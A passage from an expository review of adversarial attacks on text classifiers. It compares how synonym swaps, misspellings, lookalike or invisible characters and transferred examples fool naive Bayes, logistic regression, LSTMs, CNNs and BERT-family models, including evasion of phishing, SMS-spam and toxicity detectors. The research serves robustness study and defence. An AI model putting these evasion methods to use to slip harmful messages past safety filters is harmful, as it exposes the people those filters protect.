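Another result in the same paper makes the comparison with the LSTM even less certain. When Kuleshov and colleagues compared search methods, the LSTM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 10.9% with a search that tries the most important words first, and to 5.9% with their full search. The main results give 33.2% for the same kind of network on the same task. If the lower figures came from looser constraints, a fair comparison would require attacking naive Bayes under those constraints too. If they came from a better search under the constraints used for the main results, the LSTM was far more vulnerable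 than naive Bayes.

The two papers therefore do not show that linear models are generally more or less vulnerable than deep networks. The introduction to the 2021 paper states only that the adversarial examples affect "both deep neural networks as well as shallow linear models".

More recent work also finds that the models' ranking by accuracy depends on the attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports attacks on a word CNN, an LSTM and BERT trained to sort news by topic. The A2T attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 77% and the word CNN's to 82%. The stronger GAversary attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 62% and the word CNN's to 57%. BERT kept the highest accuracy under both attacks, though GAversary reduced it from 95% to 73%.

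### Transfer between naive Bayes and the networks

Kuleshov and colleagues used the Yelp reviews for the transfer test. This table gives the 2018 results as accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean that more examples fooled the target model.

| Source model | Naive Bayes as target | LSTM as target | Word CNN as target | Character CNN as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 20 | 77 | 75 | 88 |
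| LSTM | 67 | 17 | 64 | 83 |
| Word CNN | 63 | 64 | 17 | 84 |
| Character CNN | 77 | 85 | 87 | 23 |

The swaps transfer between naive Bayes and the networks. Examples computed on naive Bayes reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 77%, and examples computed on the LSTM reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 87.9% to 67%. Random swaps lowered the accuracy of both models by only about one percentage point.

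Naive Bayes was less accurate than the other two word-level models before the attack, so its lower accuracy under attack does not by itself show that it is the most vulnerable of the three. For both versions of the experiment, the next table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on average to examples computed on the other three, and how many points those three lost on average to examples computed on it.

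| Average loss in points | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As target, 2018 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| As target, 2021 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| As source, 2018 | 15 | 21 | 22 | 10 |
| As source, 2021 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Naive Bayes was no more vulnerable to transferred examples than the word-level networks in either year. Each target's average comes from a different set of source models, but comparing targets on the same examples gives a similar result. In 2018, examples computed on the LSTM lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes by 21 points and that of the word CNN by 31, while examples computed on the word CNN lowered naive Bayes by 25 points and the LSTM by 31. The differences were smaller in 2021 but in the same direction. The two networks may share more weaknesses with each other than with naive Bayes because both start from pretrained word vectors, which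 naive Bayes does not use.

Adversarial examples built against naive Bayes transferred less well than those built against the word-level networks in 2018, but better than those built against any of the three networks in 2021. The LSTM and the word CNN each lost about 14 points on the 2021 naive Bayes examples, more than either lost on examples built against the other. Both experiments used the same reviews and the same kinds of model, so whether a linear model makes a good surrogate for attacking a network seems to depend on the details of the attack.

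Kuleshov and colleagues attribute the character CNN's resistance to the fact that it takes letters as input, while the other three models take words. But adversarial examples made against the character CNN also transferred poorly to the word-level models.

The diagonal of the 2018 transfer table, where source and target are the same model, should match the main Yelp results, but it has 20%, 17%, 17% and 23% where the main results have 9%, 24%, 39% and 53%. Kuleshov and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have used different settings or a different sample of reviews. The diagonal is also the only 2018 result that offers any support for the abstract's claim about linear models, because naive Bayes lost 68 points there and the networks lost 72 to 78.

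The choice of baseline affects the estimated share of an attack's effect that carries over to another model. A rough estimate of this share is the points lost by the target divided by the points lost by the source. With the diagonal as the baseline, 27% of the effect carried over from naive Bayes to the LSTM and 27% in the other direction. With the main results as the baseline, the shares are 23% and 29%. The difference is much larger for the word CNN. Switching from the diagonal to the main results lowers the share from naive Bayes to the word CNN from 29% to 25%, but raises the share in the other direction from 32% to 45%. Transfer thus looks roughly symmetrical with the diagonal as the baseline, but clearly stronger towards naive Bayes with the main results.

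The 2021 diagonal does match that paper's main results. There, 32% of the effect carried over from naive Bayes to the LSTM, but only 11% from the LSTM to naive Bayes. None of these shares is a true transfer rate, because neither paper reports how many of the examples that fooled the source model also fooled the target.

### Word statistics and hidden layers

In 2018, Kuleshov and colleagues proposed two causes for these errors. One is word statistics, which affect even a model with no hidden layers. "Definitely" and "certainly" mean nearly the same thing, but if "definitely" occurs more often in the positive training reviews, naive Bayes gives it a more positive weight, and swapping one word for the other changes the score. The difference in frequency can be an accident of limited data, or it can be real, as when a word has several uses ("awfully great deal" and "awfully bad") or is more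 common in one class than in another.

The other cause lies in a network's hidden layers. A network first turns each word into a vector, and its later layers process these vectors much as an image classifier processes pixels. A swap can move the vectors into a region unlike anything in the training data, where the network's predictions are unreliable. Naive Bayes has no such layers, so it cannot make this kind of error.

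The term "embedding-based" can be confusing because Kuleshov and colleagues used it differently in 2018 and 2021. In 2018, they used it for errors from word statistics and called errors from hidden layers "representation-based". In 2021, they used it for weaknesses in how a network handles the vectors, which is closer to the earlier meaning of "representation-based".

The 2021 paper gives a theory of the accidental part of the first cause. Suppose most words are uninformative, that is, equally common in both classes. Their naive Bayes weights should then be zero, but the model estimates each weight from a finite sample. If a word makes up a share p of the words in each class, and the classes contain D₀ and D₁ words, its estimated weight is approximately normal with mean zero and variance (1/p − 1)(1/D₀ + 1/D₁). Rare words have the noisiest weights, and more data makes all the weights less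 noisy. Out of V uninformative words, the expected number with a weight above a threshold γ is V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A large vocabulary will therefore contain many words that seem to indicate a class by chance.

To apply this to synonym swaps, suppose a text's score exceeds the decision threshold by M and the attacker may make T swaps. The attack succeeds if each swap lowers the score by at least M/T. A swap replaces one noisy weight with another, so the change in score has standard deviation √2σ. If each word has S synonyms, the chance that at least one of them lowers the score enough is 1 − Φ(M/(√2Tσ))^S. The attack therefore succeeds if at least T words in the text have such a synonym.

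Take a 100-word review with a margin of 5, of which 90 words are uninformative, and let the attacker make ten swaps. Each swap then has to gain 0.5. Suppose each uninformative word and each of its 15 synonyms makes up one in 100,000 of the training words. With five million training words per class, σ is 0.2, and about 40 of the 90 words have a synonym that gains enough, so the attack succeeds easily. With fifty million words per class, σ falls to about 0.06 and practically none do. (Kuleshov and colleagues use a quarter of this variance in their published results, which makes those results conservative lower bounds.)

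Naive Bayes was not much easier to fool after training on 5,300 news articles than after training on 560,000 Yelp reviews. Its accuracy under attack was 9% on both tasks in 2018, and in 2021 it was 51% on news and 45% on Yelp. If chance were the main cause, the smaller training set should have made it much easier to fool. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differ in length and in how clearly their words indicate the label, but it suggests that real differences in how people use near-synonyms, which more data would not remove, matter at least as much as chance.

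Extending the theory to networks also requires assuming that a word correlated with a class by chance raises a network's score for that class. This is true of naive Bayes by construction, because the correlation is the weight. For networks, Kuleshov and colleagues cite their main experiments, but those measure accuracy under attack, not the effect of individual words that correlate with a class by chance.

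An experiment on genes provides some evidence for the role of the vectors. Training an LSTM on slightly perturbed vectors raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%. One would expect this if part of the problem lies in the hidden layers, although the attack still fooled the network on most inputs.

One simple explanation for transfer is that all four models trained on the same Yelp reviews and could have learned the same correlations from the word statistics. Errors specific to a network's hidden layers need not affect naive Bayes. Training the source and target models on separate reviews would test this explanation. Chance correlations would then mostly fail to transfer, while real differences in word usage would still transfer. Neither paper includes this experiment.

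### Whether the swaps preserve the label

Kuleshov and colleagues checked whether the swaps left the true labels unchanged by asking crowd workers to label 100 test texts per task and their altered versions. Five workers judged each text. On the altered versions, accuracy rose from 87% to 93% for spam, but fell from 93% to 87% for Yelp and from 64% to 58% for news. The workers also rated the writing quality of each text from 1 to 5, and the average changed by no more than 0.25 on any task.

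The Yelp result is reassuring because the swaps lowered the classifier's accuracy far more than people's, which fell by six points. The news result is less informative because people did little better on the original articles than guessing, which would be right about half the time. These checks cover only examples computed on the LSTM. The printed examples for naive Bayes include some poor substitutions. In a review of a Thai restaurant, the attack twice changed "worst" to "largest" and changed "chewy" to "succulent", although the review remained clearly negative. The attacks on the networks made similar mistakes, such as changing "fries" to "nuggets", so it is unclear whether bad swaps inflated the results more for naive Bayes than for the networks.

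In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues also asked people to compare 500 altered Yelp reviews and 500 altered news articles with the originals. On a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (identical), 57% of the reviews and 51% of the articles scored 4 or 5. About a fifth of each group scored 1 or 2. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that readers would not normally see both versions. This is a fair defence if the attack only has to preserve the label, but it does not support the 2018 abstract's claim that the synonyms "don't change its meaning".

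Chiang and Lee (2022) tested that claim for attacks of the same type in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They took words that a later attack had replaced and looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in vectors adjusted in the same way. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms according to WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence. Another 1.6 were different forms of the same word. WordNet is a strict standard, and the 15 or 20 nearest words probably include a higher share of synonyms than the nearest 30. Even so, most of the candidates were clearly not synonyms in the usual sense.

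Human judgements support the same conclusion. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes a survey in which crowd workers tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the surrounding text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of the perturbations from two later synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

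Stricter constraints would presumably make all four of Kuleshov and colleagues' models harder to fool, but not necessarily equally. On Yelp, naive Bayes's accuracy under attack was 35 points higher with the 2021 settings than in 2018, while the word CNN's was 4 points lower.

### Graphs and genes

The 2021 paper applies the same definition to other discrete inputs. The attack requires only a rule for deciding which inputs are equivalent. For graphs that represent proteins and other molecules, Kuleshov and colleagues treat two graphs as equivalent if they differ only in how their vertices are numbered. Searching over new numberings reduced a graph neural network's accuracy from 65% to 30% on one protein dataset, with similar drops on two others. The paper does not compare this network with a linear model.

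These graph results are hard to interpret. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the change as reordering the rows of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which vertices are linked. Reordering only the rows usually produces a different graph, because renumbering the vertices would reorder the columns in the same way. Renumbering also cannot change the output of many graph networks, because they add up or average the results for all vertices. Either the attack changed the graphs themselves, or this network depended on the order of the vertices.

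Synonyms are much better defined for genes than for words. DNA is a sequence of four nucleotides, written A, C, G and T, and cells read a gene in groups of three, called codons. Each codon specifies an amino acid, the building block of proteins, and several codons often specify the same one. Replacing a codon with one of these alternatives leaves the protein unchanged, so judging whether a swap is acceptable doesn't require word vectors or a language model.

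Kuleshov and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise stretches of mouse genes that code for proteins. They made negative examples by randomly changing half the nucleotides in real stretches. Naive Bayes received counts of the 256 possible runs of four nucleotides, while an LSTM and a CNN read the sequence directly.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Nucleotides replaced |
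|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 8.7% | about 5% |
| LSTM | 94.6% | 8.9% | 9% to 10% |
| CNN | 90.8% | 8.0% | 9% to 10% |

The attack fooled all the models almost every time, so their accuracy under attack hardly differs, and the number of changes is more informative. For a sequence of 400 nucleotides, the attack needed about 20 changes to fool naive Bayes and nearly 40 to fool the networks. Kuleshov and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes is easier to fool on this task. This difference is the clearest evidence in either paper that the linear model was more vulnerable, though the greedy search may have used more changes on the networks than an exact search would need.

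Part of the difference may come from how naive Bayes represents the sequence. Each nucleotide belongs to up to four overlapping runs of four, so one replacement can lower four counts that favour the correct label and raise four that favour the wrong one. An attacker would have much less influence over a linear model that used only single-nucleotide counts, although that model would probably be less accurate.

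The correct label after a swap is also unclear. The swaps preserve the protein, but organisms use some equivalent codons more often than others, so a classifier could reasonably treat an unusual choice of codons as evidence that a sequence is not a natural mouse gene. This difference in codon frequency is like a real difference between two near-synonyms, and a larger training set would teach the model to use it more accurately.

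Later work has extended these attacks to language models trained on DNA, again without a linear model for comparison. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) attacked three such models by changing single nucleotides, changing whole codons, and translating a sequence into a protein and back into one of the DNA sequences that could encode it. Changing single nucleotides reduced accuracy the most but risked altering the sequence's biological meaning. Translating to a protein and back preserved the meaning best and reduced accuracy less.

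## Logistic regression tested beside neural text classifiers

The naive Bayes experiments did not settle whether linear models are easier to fool than networks, because the ranking changed with the attack's settings. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) similarly compared logistic regression with a CNN and an LSTM, using an attack that can misspell words as well as swap them. They concluded that the linear model is "more susceptible to adversarial texts" than the networks, but this holds on only two of their three datasets.

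### Misspellings and word swaps in TextBugger

TextBugger can change a word such as "foolish" in five ways. It can insert a space ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two adjacent letters ("fooilsh"), replace a letter with a lookalike character or one from a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one of the five nearest by word vector ("silly"). The white-box version ranks words by how strongly each affects the model's confidence in the correct label. It works down the list, tries the edits on each word, and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It stops when the predicted label changes, or gives up if the altered text's estimated similarity in meaning to the original falls to 0.8 or below.

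The attack ranks the words only once, and on a network this ranking can become inaccurate as the text changes. So, as with the synonym swaps, the networks may look more robust than they are.

Two of the datasets contain film reviews. Those in IMDB average 216 words, while MR has snippets averaging 32 words. The third dataset, from a Kaggle competition, contains Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, averaging 55 words. The attack was computed separately on each model.

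| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 82.1% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| IMDB | CNN | 89.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 90.7% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| MR | Logistic regression | 73.7% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| MR | CNN | 78.1% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| MR | LSTM | 80.1% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Kaggle | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
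| Kaggle | CNN | 93.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| Kaggle | LSTM | 90.7% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

Logistic regression was the easiest model to fool on both sets of film reviews, but on the toxic comments the LSTM was slightly easier and needed fewer changes. Li and colleagues also tried two weaker attacks adapted from image research, which shift the word vectors and then find the nearest real words. Logistic regression was also the easiest to fool with these attacks, except in one case where the LSTM was easier to fool on toxic comments.

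These weaker attacks need word vectors that they can shift, so the logistic regression probably took word vectors as input instead of word counts, though the paper does not specify the input. The model would still be linear in those vectors, but it may not respond to a misspelling exactly as a bag-of-words model does.

Logistic regression was also the least accurate model on every dataset, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A less accurate model probably classifies more texts by a narrow margin, which would make it easier to fool whether or not it is linear. The LSTM was easier to fool than logistic regression only on the toxic comments, where the two models' accuracies were closest. This single exception is weak evidence, but it means the film-review results cannot be attributed to linearity alone.

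Retraining on 2,000 adversarial texts helped the networks more than it helped logistic regression. Afterwards, adversarial texts fooled logistic regression 24% to 28% of the time and the networks 11% to 17% of the time. These figures seem to come from existing adversarial texts, so an attack computed on the retrained models might succeed more often.

Crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, close to the 95.5% of unaltered texts they classified correctly. *ReinforceBug* (2021) later reported that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average and often altered web addresses, which could make a phishing message useless. Its tests used other datasets and models, so they do not contradict the lower figures above, but they suggest that the attack's success rate can include many texts that no attacker would want to send.

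### Transfer to and from logistic regression

Li and colleagues then tried each model's adversarial texts on the other two. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Source and target | IMDB | MR | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression to CNN | 20.3% | 18.3% | 28.6% |
| Logistic regression to LSTM | 14.5% | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| CNN to logistic regression | 28.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| LSTM to logistic regression | 28.8% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
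| CNN to LSTM | 21.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| LSTM to CNN | 23.8% | 24.6% | 26.9% |

Transferred texts fooled logistic regression about as often as they fooled the neural networks. Averaged over the three datasets, the rate was 25% for logistic regression, 24% for the CNN and 27% for the LSTM. Logistic regression was also not clearly a worse source of attacks than the networks. Attacks transferred better to logistic regression than from it on IMDB, but better from it on the toxic comments. The better direction varied just as much in the naive Bayes experiments.

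Small differences between these figures mean little. When the source and target are the same model, the paper gives the white-box success rate, so the other figures are probably percentages of all attacked texts, not only those that fooled the source. The white-box rate for the LSTM on MR is 88.2% here but 80.2% in the main results.

The same texts also fooled commercial services. Of the three models, logistic regression was the best source against four of the five services tested on MR and four of the five tested on toxic comments, but the worst against all five on IMDB. Its highest success rate, 54.3%, was against the toxicity detector ParallelDots, which had misclassified 28% of comments before any attack. The paper does not say whether the 54.3% excludes such errors.

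### What a misspelling does to the input

A bag-of-words model ignores any word outside its fixed vocabulary. Changing "terrible" to "terrib1e" therefore deletes the word from the input, whereas a synonym swap replaces one learned weight with another. Suppose a linear model gives a film review a score of −2.2, where a negative score means a bad review, and the weight of "terrible" is −2.0. The misspelling raises the score to −0.2, not quite enough to change the label. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful", which has a weight of −1.7, raises the score only to −1.9. But a rare synonym that happens to have a weight of +0.4 would raise it to +0.2 and change the label.

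Misspellings can usually only remove evidence. Once the attacker has misspelled every word that supports the correct label, the score depends only on the model's intercept and the words that support the wrong label. If that score still favors the correct label, more misspellings will not help. Synonym swaps can add evidence for the wrong label, but only if a suitable synonym exists.

BERT and similar models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces from their vocabulary, so "folish" might become "fol" and "ish". The model can then infer the word's meaning from the pieces and the surrounding words. But the pieces also have learned meanings of their own, which can make that inference wrong. *Adv-BERT* (2020) suggests this as one explanation for BERT's sensitivity to typos.

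*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) showed that word pieces also give the attacker more to choose from. A model with a fixed vocabulary of whole words replaces nearly all misspellings of a word with the same "unknown" marker. A word-piece model receives each misspelling as a different input, so the attacker can try them all and use the most damaging one. Pruthi and colleagues did this with every permitted one-character edit to short film reviews. The accuracy of an LSTM that reads whole words fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while BERT's fell from 90.3% to 45.8%.

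The difference was greatest for edits that can be made in the most ways. Inserting a letter reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 60.0% and BERT's to 46.2%. Swapping two adjacent letters, which can be done in only a few ways per word, left both at about 64%, though BERT lost more because it started from a higher accuracy. These tests did not include a linear model, but a bag-of-words model would also limit the attacker to little more than deleting words.

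Misspellings chosen without regard to the model should damage a bag-of-words model more than a word-piece model, because the bag-of-words model loses the misspelled word completely. If the attacker can search for the most damaging misspelling, the word-piece model may be more vulnerable.

A linear model can also count short runs of characters instead of whole words, and "fo0lish" still shares the three-letter runs "lis" and "ish" with "foolish". *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) compared word-based and character-based hate-speech detectors. Combining its two most effective attacks completely defeated every word-based detector but only impaired the character-based ones. Some of the vulnerability of bag-of-words models to misspellings therefore comes from their vocabulary, not their linearity.

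### Comparisons with fine-tuned transformers

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that is usually trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned for a particular task. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with logistic regression on word frequencies. Both models learned from the same collection of 82,255 emails, although DistilBERT used a smaller sample of it. Their accuracy on ordinary emails was nearly identical, at 98.59% for logistic regression and 99.04% for DistilBERT.

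Both models then classified 275 altered emails from a 2023 study, which had used four attacks that swap or misspell words. Logistic regression classified 64.00% correctly and DistilBERT 63.64%, a difference of one email. Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not recompute the attacks on either model, so this tests transfer from another source, which they do not name. The results are weak evidence of which model would be more vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

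It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the alterations. Most of the errors were legitimate emails flagged as phishing: 78 of 112 for logistic regression and 85 of 112 for DistilBERT. Logistic regression caught 87% of the altered phishing emails and DistilBERT 91%, slightly more than the 85% and 89% they caught of 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails that had not been altered to fool a classifier. The 275 emails may have differed from the training data in other ways, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the unaltered versions, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

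The result was very different for phishing by text message. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) tested random forest and XGBoost models that use word frequencies. Both combine many decision trees, so they are not linear, but they have a fixed vocabulary like a bag-of-words linear model. The other models were a neural network that reads whole words and two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, which combine the share of phishing messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are phishing.

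| Model | No attack | Altered characters | Altered spacing | Translated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Whole-word neural network | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

These figures are for the heaviest edits, and the attacks differed between models. For the first three, Gemini, Google's language model, rewrote messages with no information about the model under attack. For the transformers, the edits targeted up to ten word pieces that received the most attention in the model. Chiuseni and colleagues had first tried untargeted edits, which lowered the transformers' F1 scores by less than 3%. Random forest and mBERT performed about equally well before the attack, so better initial performance does not explain the gap between them.

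Only 1.3% of the messages in this dataset were malicious, so a model that no longer recognises any words in a message will probably classify it as harmless. Deleting the suspicious words is therefore enough to evade detection. This may be why misspellings did much more damage here than in the phishing emails, where the two classes were almost equally common.

The attack on the transformers was also fairly weak. It used attention to choose which pieces to alter but, unlike the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, did not try different misspellings to find the most damaging one. The transformers' advantage might shrink under such a search. The test set was small too, with only about 71 malicious messages.

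*An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022), an earlier comparison of fifteen text-message spam filters, also favoured transformers. It applied six kinds of edit to typical spam words, and the simpler models generally lost more accuracy than the deep ones. Inserting spaces was the most effective edit against thirteen of the fifteen.

Spammers can use such edits in practice. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent test messages containing invisible characters or lookalike letters from other alphabets, and both kinds of edit reached Android phones and iPhones intact. Retraining filters on altered spam protected them well against similar edits, but much less well against lookalike letters if the training examples included none.

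The evidence comparing bag-of-words linear models with transformers is therefore thin. None of these studies computes separate attacks against a linear model and a transformer that had similar accuracy before the attack. The only white-box comparison that includes logistic regression is by Li and colleagues, and its networks are older than BERT.

| Study | Edits | How the edits were chosen | Weaker model |
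|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, film reviews | Misspellings and word swaps | For each model | Logistic regression |
| Li and colleagues, toxic comments | Misspellings and word swaps | For each model | LSTM, by a small margin |
| Pruthi and colleagues | One-character misspellings | For each model | BERT, compared with a whole-word LSTM |
| Ahmed and Pourmoafi | Misspellings and word swaps | On an unnamed source | No clear difference |
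| Chiuseni and colleagues | Characters, spacing and translation | Targeted only for transformers | Bag-of-words tree models |
| *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* | Six kinds, including added spaces | From a list of spam words | Simpler models |

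## Word swaps across 63 neural text classifiers

The comparisons so far involve three or four models that differ in several ways at once. When a character CNN resists examples computed on an LSTM, the cause could be its input, its architecture or its lack of pretrained word vectors. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by training 63 neural text classifiers and measuring transfer between every pair.

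None of the 63 models is linear. Sixty of them pair one of ten networks with one of six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs (which read the text in both directions) and CNNs, with one to four layers, or up to six for the CNNs. Four of the inputs are whole words, whose vectors are either random at the start or taken from one of three pretrained sets (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). The fifth input is single characters, and the sixth combines words and characters using ELMo, a pretrained network. The other three models are BERT and two variants of it, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read word pieces.

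Yuan and colleagues used two synonym attacks, a greedy search called PWWS and a method that evolves a population of altered texts. Both take replacements of the same part of speech from WordNet. The texts came from MR, a set of film-review snippets, and AG News, a set of news items on four topics. For each source model, the researchers attacked 1,000 test texts and tried 500 of the successful examples on the other models.

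### Which differences reduce transfer most

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of one design choice by holding the others fixed. For example, if the target was a two-layer LSTM with randomly initialized word vectors, they tested the effect of architecture using a bidirectional LSTM and a CNN as sources, both of which matched the target in everything else.

They then measured how far each transfer rate fell below the target's base rate, which is the transfer rate between two copies of the target that differ only in their random starts. This shortfall, shown in the table in percentage points, estimates the effect of the design choice alone. Tokenisation is how a model splits text into units.

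| What differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, population attack | MR, population attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the effect sizes differ. A difference in tokenisation reduced transfer by nearly 30 points with PWWS but by only 3 to 5 with the population attack, where a source with the wrong tokenisation was almost as good as a retrained copy of the target. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference between the attacks. The population attack may change more words than it needs to, which would move its examples further past the source's decision boundary. Tokenisation was a serious barrier only for PWWS, and the more detailed results below all come from PWWS on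 AG News.

The next table gives the percentage of examples that transferred between models with different inputs, without the base rate subtracted. The word-level models are those with random starting vectors.

| Source | Words | Characters | Words and characters | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 45.7 | 21.4 | 31.5 | 16.6 |
| Characters | 26.1 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| Words and characters | 40.6 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 21.6 |
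| Word pieces | 34.8 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

Examples computed on word-level models fooled character-level models less than half as often as they fooled other word-level models. Examples computed on character-level models also transferred poorly, as in the four-model test by Kuleshov and colleagues. The comparison between words and characters is the least confounded one here. The models that combine the two also have ELMo's pretraining, and the only models that use word pieces are in the BERT family, which also differs from the rest in architecture and pretraining, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of word pieces.

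Yuan and colleagues also conclude that pretrained word vectors make a model harder to fool with transferred examples, but the evidence is slight. Averaged over all sources, examples fooled models with randomly initialized vectors 41.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for word2vec, 41.2% for fastText and 38.4% for GloVe.

### Why BERT is a harder target than source

Transfer between two kinds of model can be much easier in one direction than the other. Here are the rates by architecture, in percent.

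| Source | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

The BERT family was hard to fool, but its adversarial examples transferred about as well as those from other models. LSTM examples fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while BERT-family examples fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT-family examples also fooled LSTMs more often than CNN examples did, and they fooled CNNs about as often as LSTM examples did. The table therefore hardly supports Yuan and colleagues' statement that BERT-family examples transfer slightly worse than others.

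Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the predictions of BERT and its relatives depend on more of the words in a text. They measure how much a prediction depends on a word by replacing the word with an "unknown" marker and recording the change in the log-probability of the correct label. In a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing "Storage" with "depot" lowered the log-probability by more than 1 in six of twelve word-level models, but by at most 0.01 in the BERT family.

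A made-up example shows how this could make transfer asymmetrical. Suppose an LSTM gets 40% of its evidence from each of two keywords and 2.5% from each of eight other words, while BERT gets 10% from each of the ten. Swapping a word removes its evidence, and a model's label changes once more than half of its evidence is gone. Swapping the two keywords fools the LSTM but removes only 20% of BERT's evidence. Fooling BERT takes six swaps, and any six that include at least one keyword also fool the LSTM. If the attacker picks six of the ten words at random, there is an 87% chance that they include a keyword.

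The only published evidence for this explanation is one news item and a similar observation in an earlier study. Pretraining is another possible cause, but more pretraining doesn't always make a model harder to fool. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text than BERT, yet examples computed on a two-layer LSTM with word2vec vectors fooled RoBERTa 17% of the time and BERT 12%.

The transfer rate ignores texts on which the attack failed against the source model, which may also explain part of the asymmetry. In a separate test that allowed changes to 30% of the words, PWWS fooled BERT on 33.2% of AG News texts and an LSTM on 64.1%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates gives about 12% of all attacked texts fooling both models, whichever was the source. This is only a rough check, because the transfer experiment must have used different limits or more texts. A one-third success rate on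 1,000 texts would not yield 500 examples.

TextFooler, another attack from the same year, shows a smaller asymmetry in the same direction. Introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), it ranks words by importance and replaces them with near-synonyms. On IMDB film reviews, examples made against BERT fooled a word CNN 15.9% of the time and an LSTM 14.9%, while examples made against the CNN and LSTM fooled BERT 9.8% and 12.1% of the time. These rates may be low because TextFooler stops as soon as the source model's label changes and, when several replacements would change it, picks the one closest in meaning. Transfer was much higher, at 32% to 51%, for very short texts in a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

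Examples computed on BERT, the most accurate model, do not transfer best to every target, though Jin and colleagues conclude that they transfer best overall. On IMDB, examples computed on the LSTM fooled the CNN 25.1% of the time, compared with 15.9% for those computed on BERT.

### Attacking several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can compute adversarial examples on several source models. Yuan and colleagues average the models' logits, the raw scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities, and attack the average. Suppose one swap lowers the correct label's logit by 1.0 on the first model and not at all on the second, while another lowers it by 0.6 on both. An attacker with only the first model would pick the first swap. Averaging favours the second swap, which lowers the average logit by 0.6 rather than 0.5 and is more likely to work on a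 third model.

Choosing the members is a search problem in itself, and Yuan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to solve it. Let r(s, t, a) be the rate at which examples computed on source s with attack a fool target t. The score of a set S is the average over all targets t of

max over s in S of [ min over a of r(s, t, a) ],

leaving out s = t. In other words, each source counts at the transfer rate of its less successful attack, and each target counts at the rate of the best source in the set. A set therefore scores well if every target has at least one good source in it, even if no single member is good against all of them. The algorithm repeatedly merges two high-scoring sets, draws a new set from the result and sometimes replaces one member. It needs only the pairwise rates already measured, so it can compare many sets without running new attacks.

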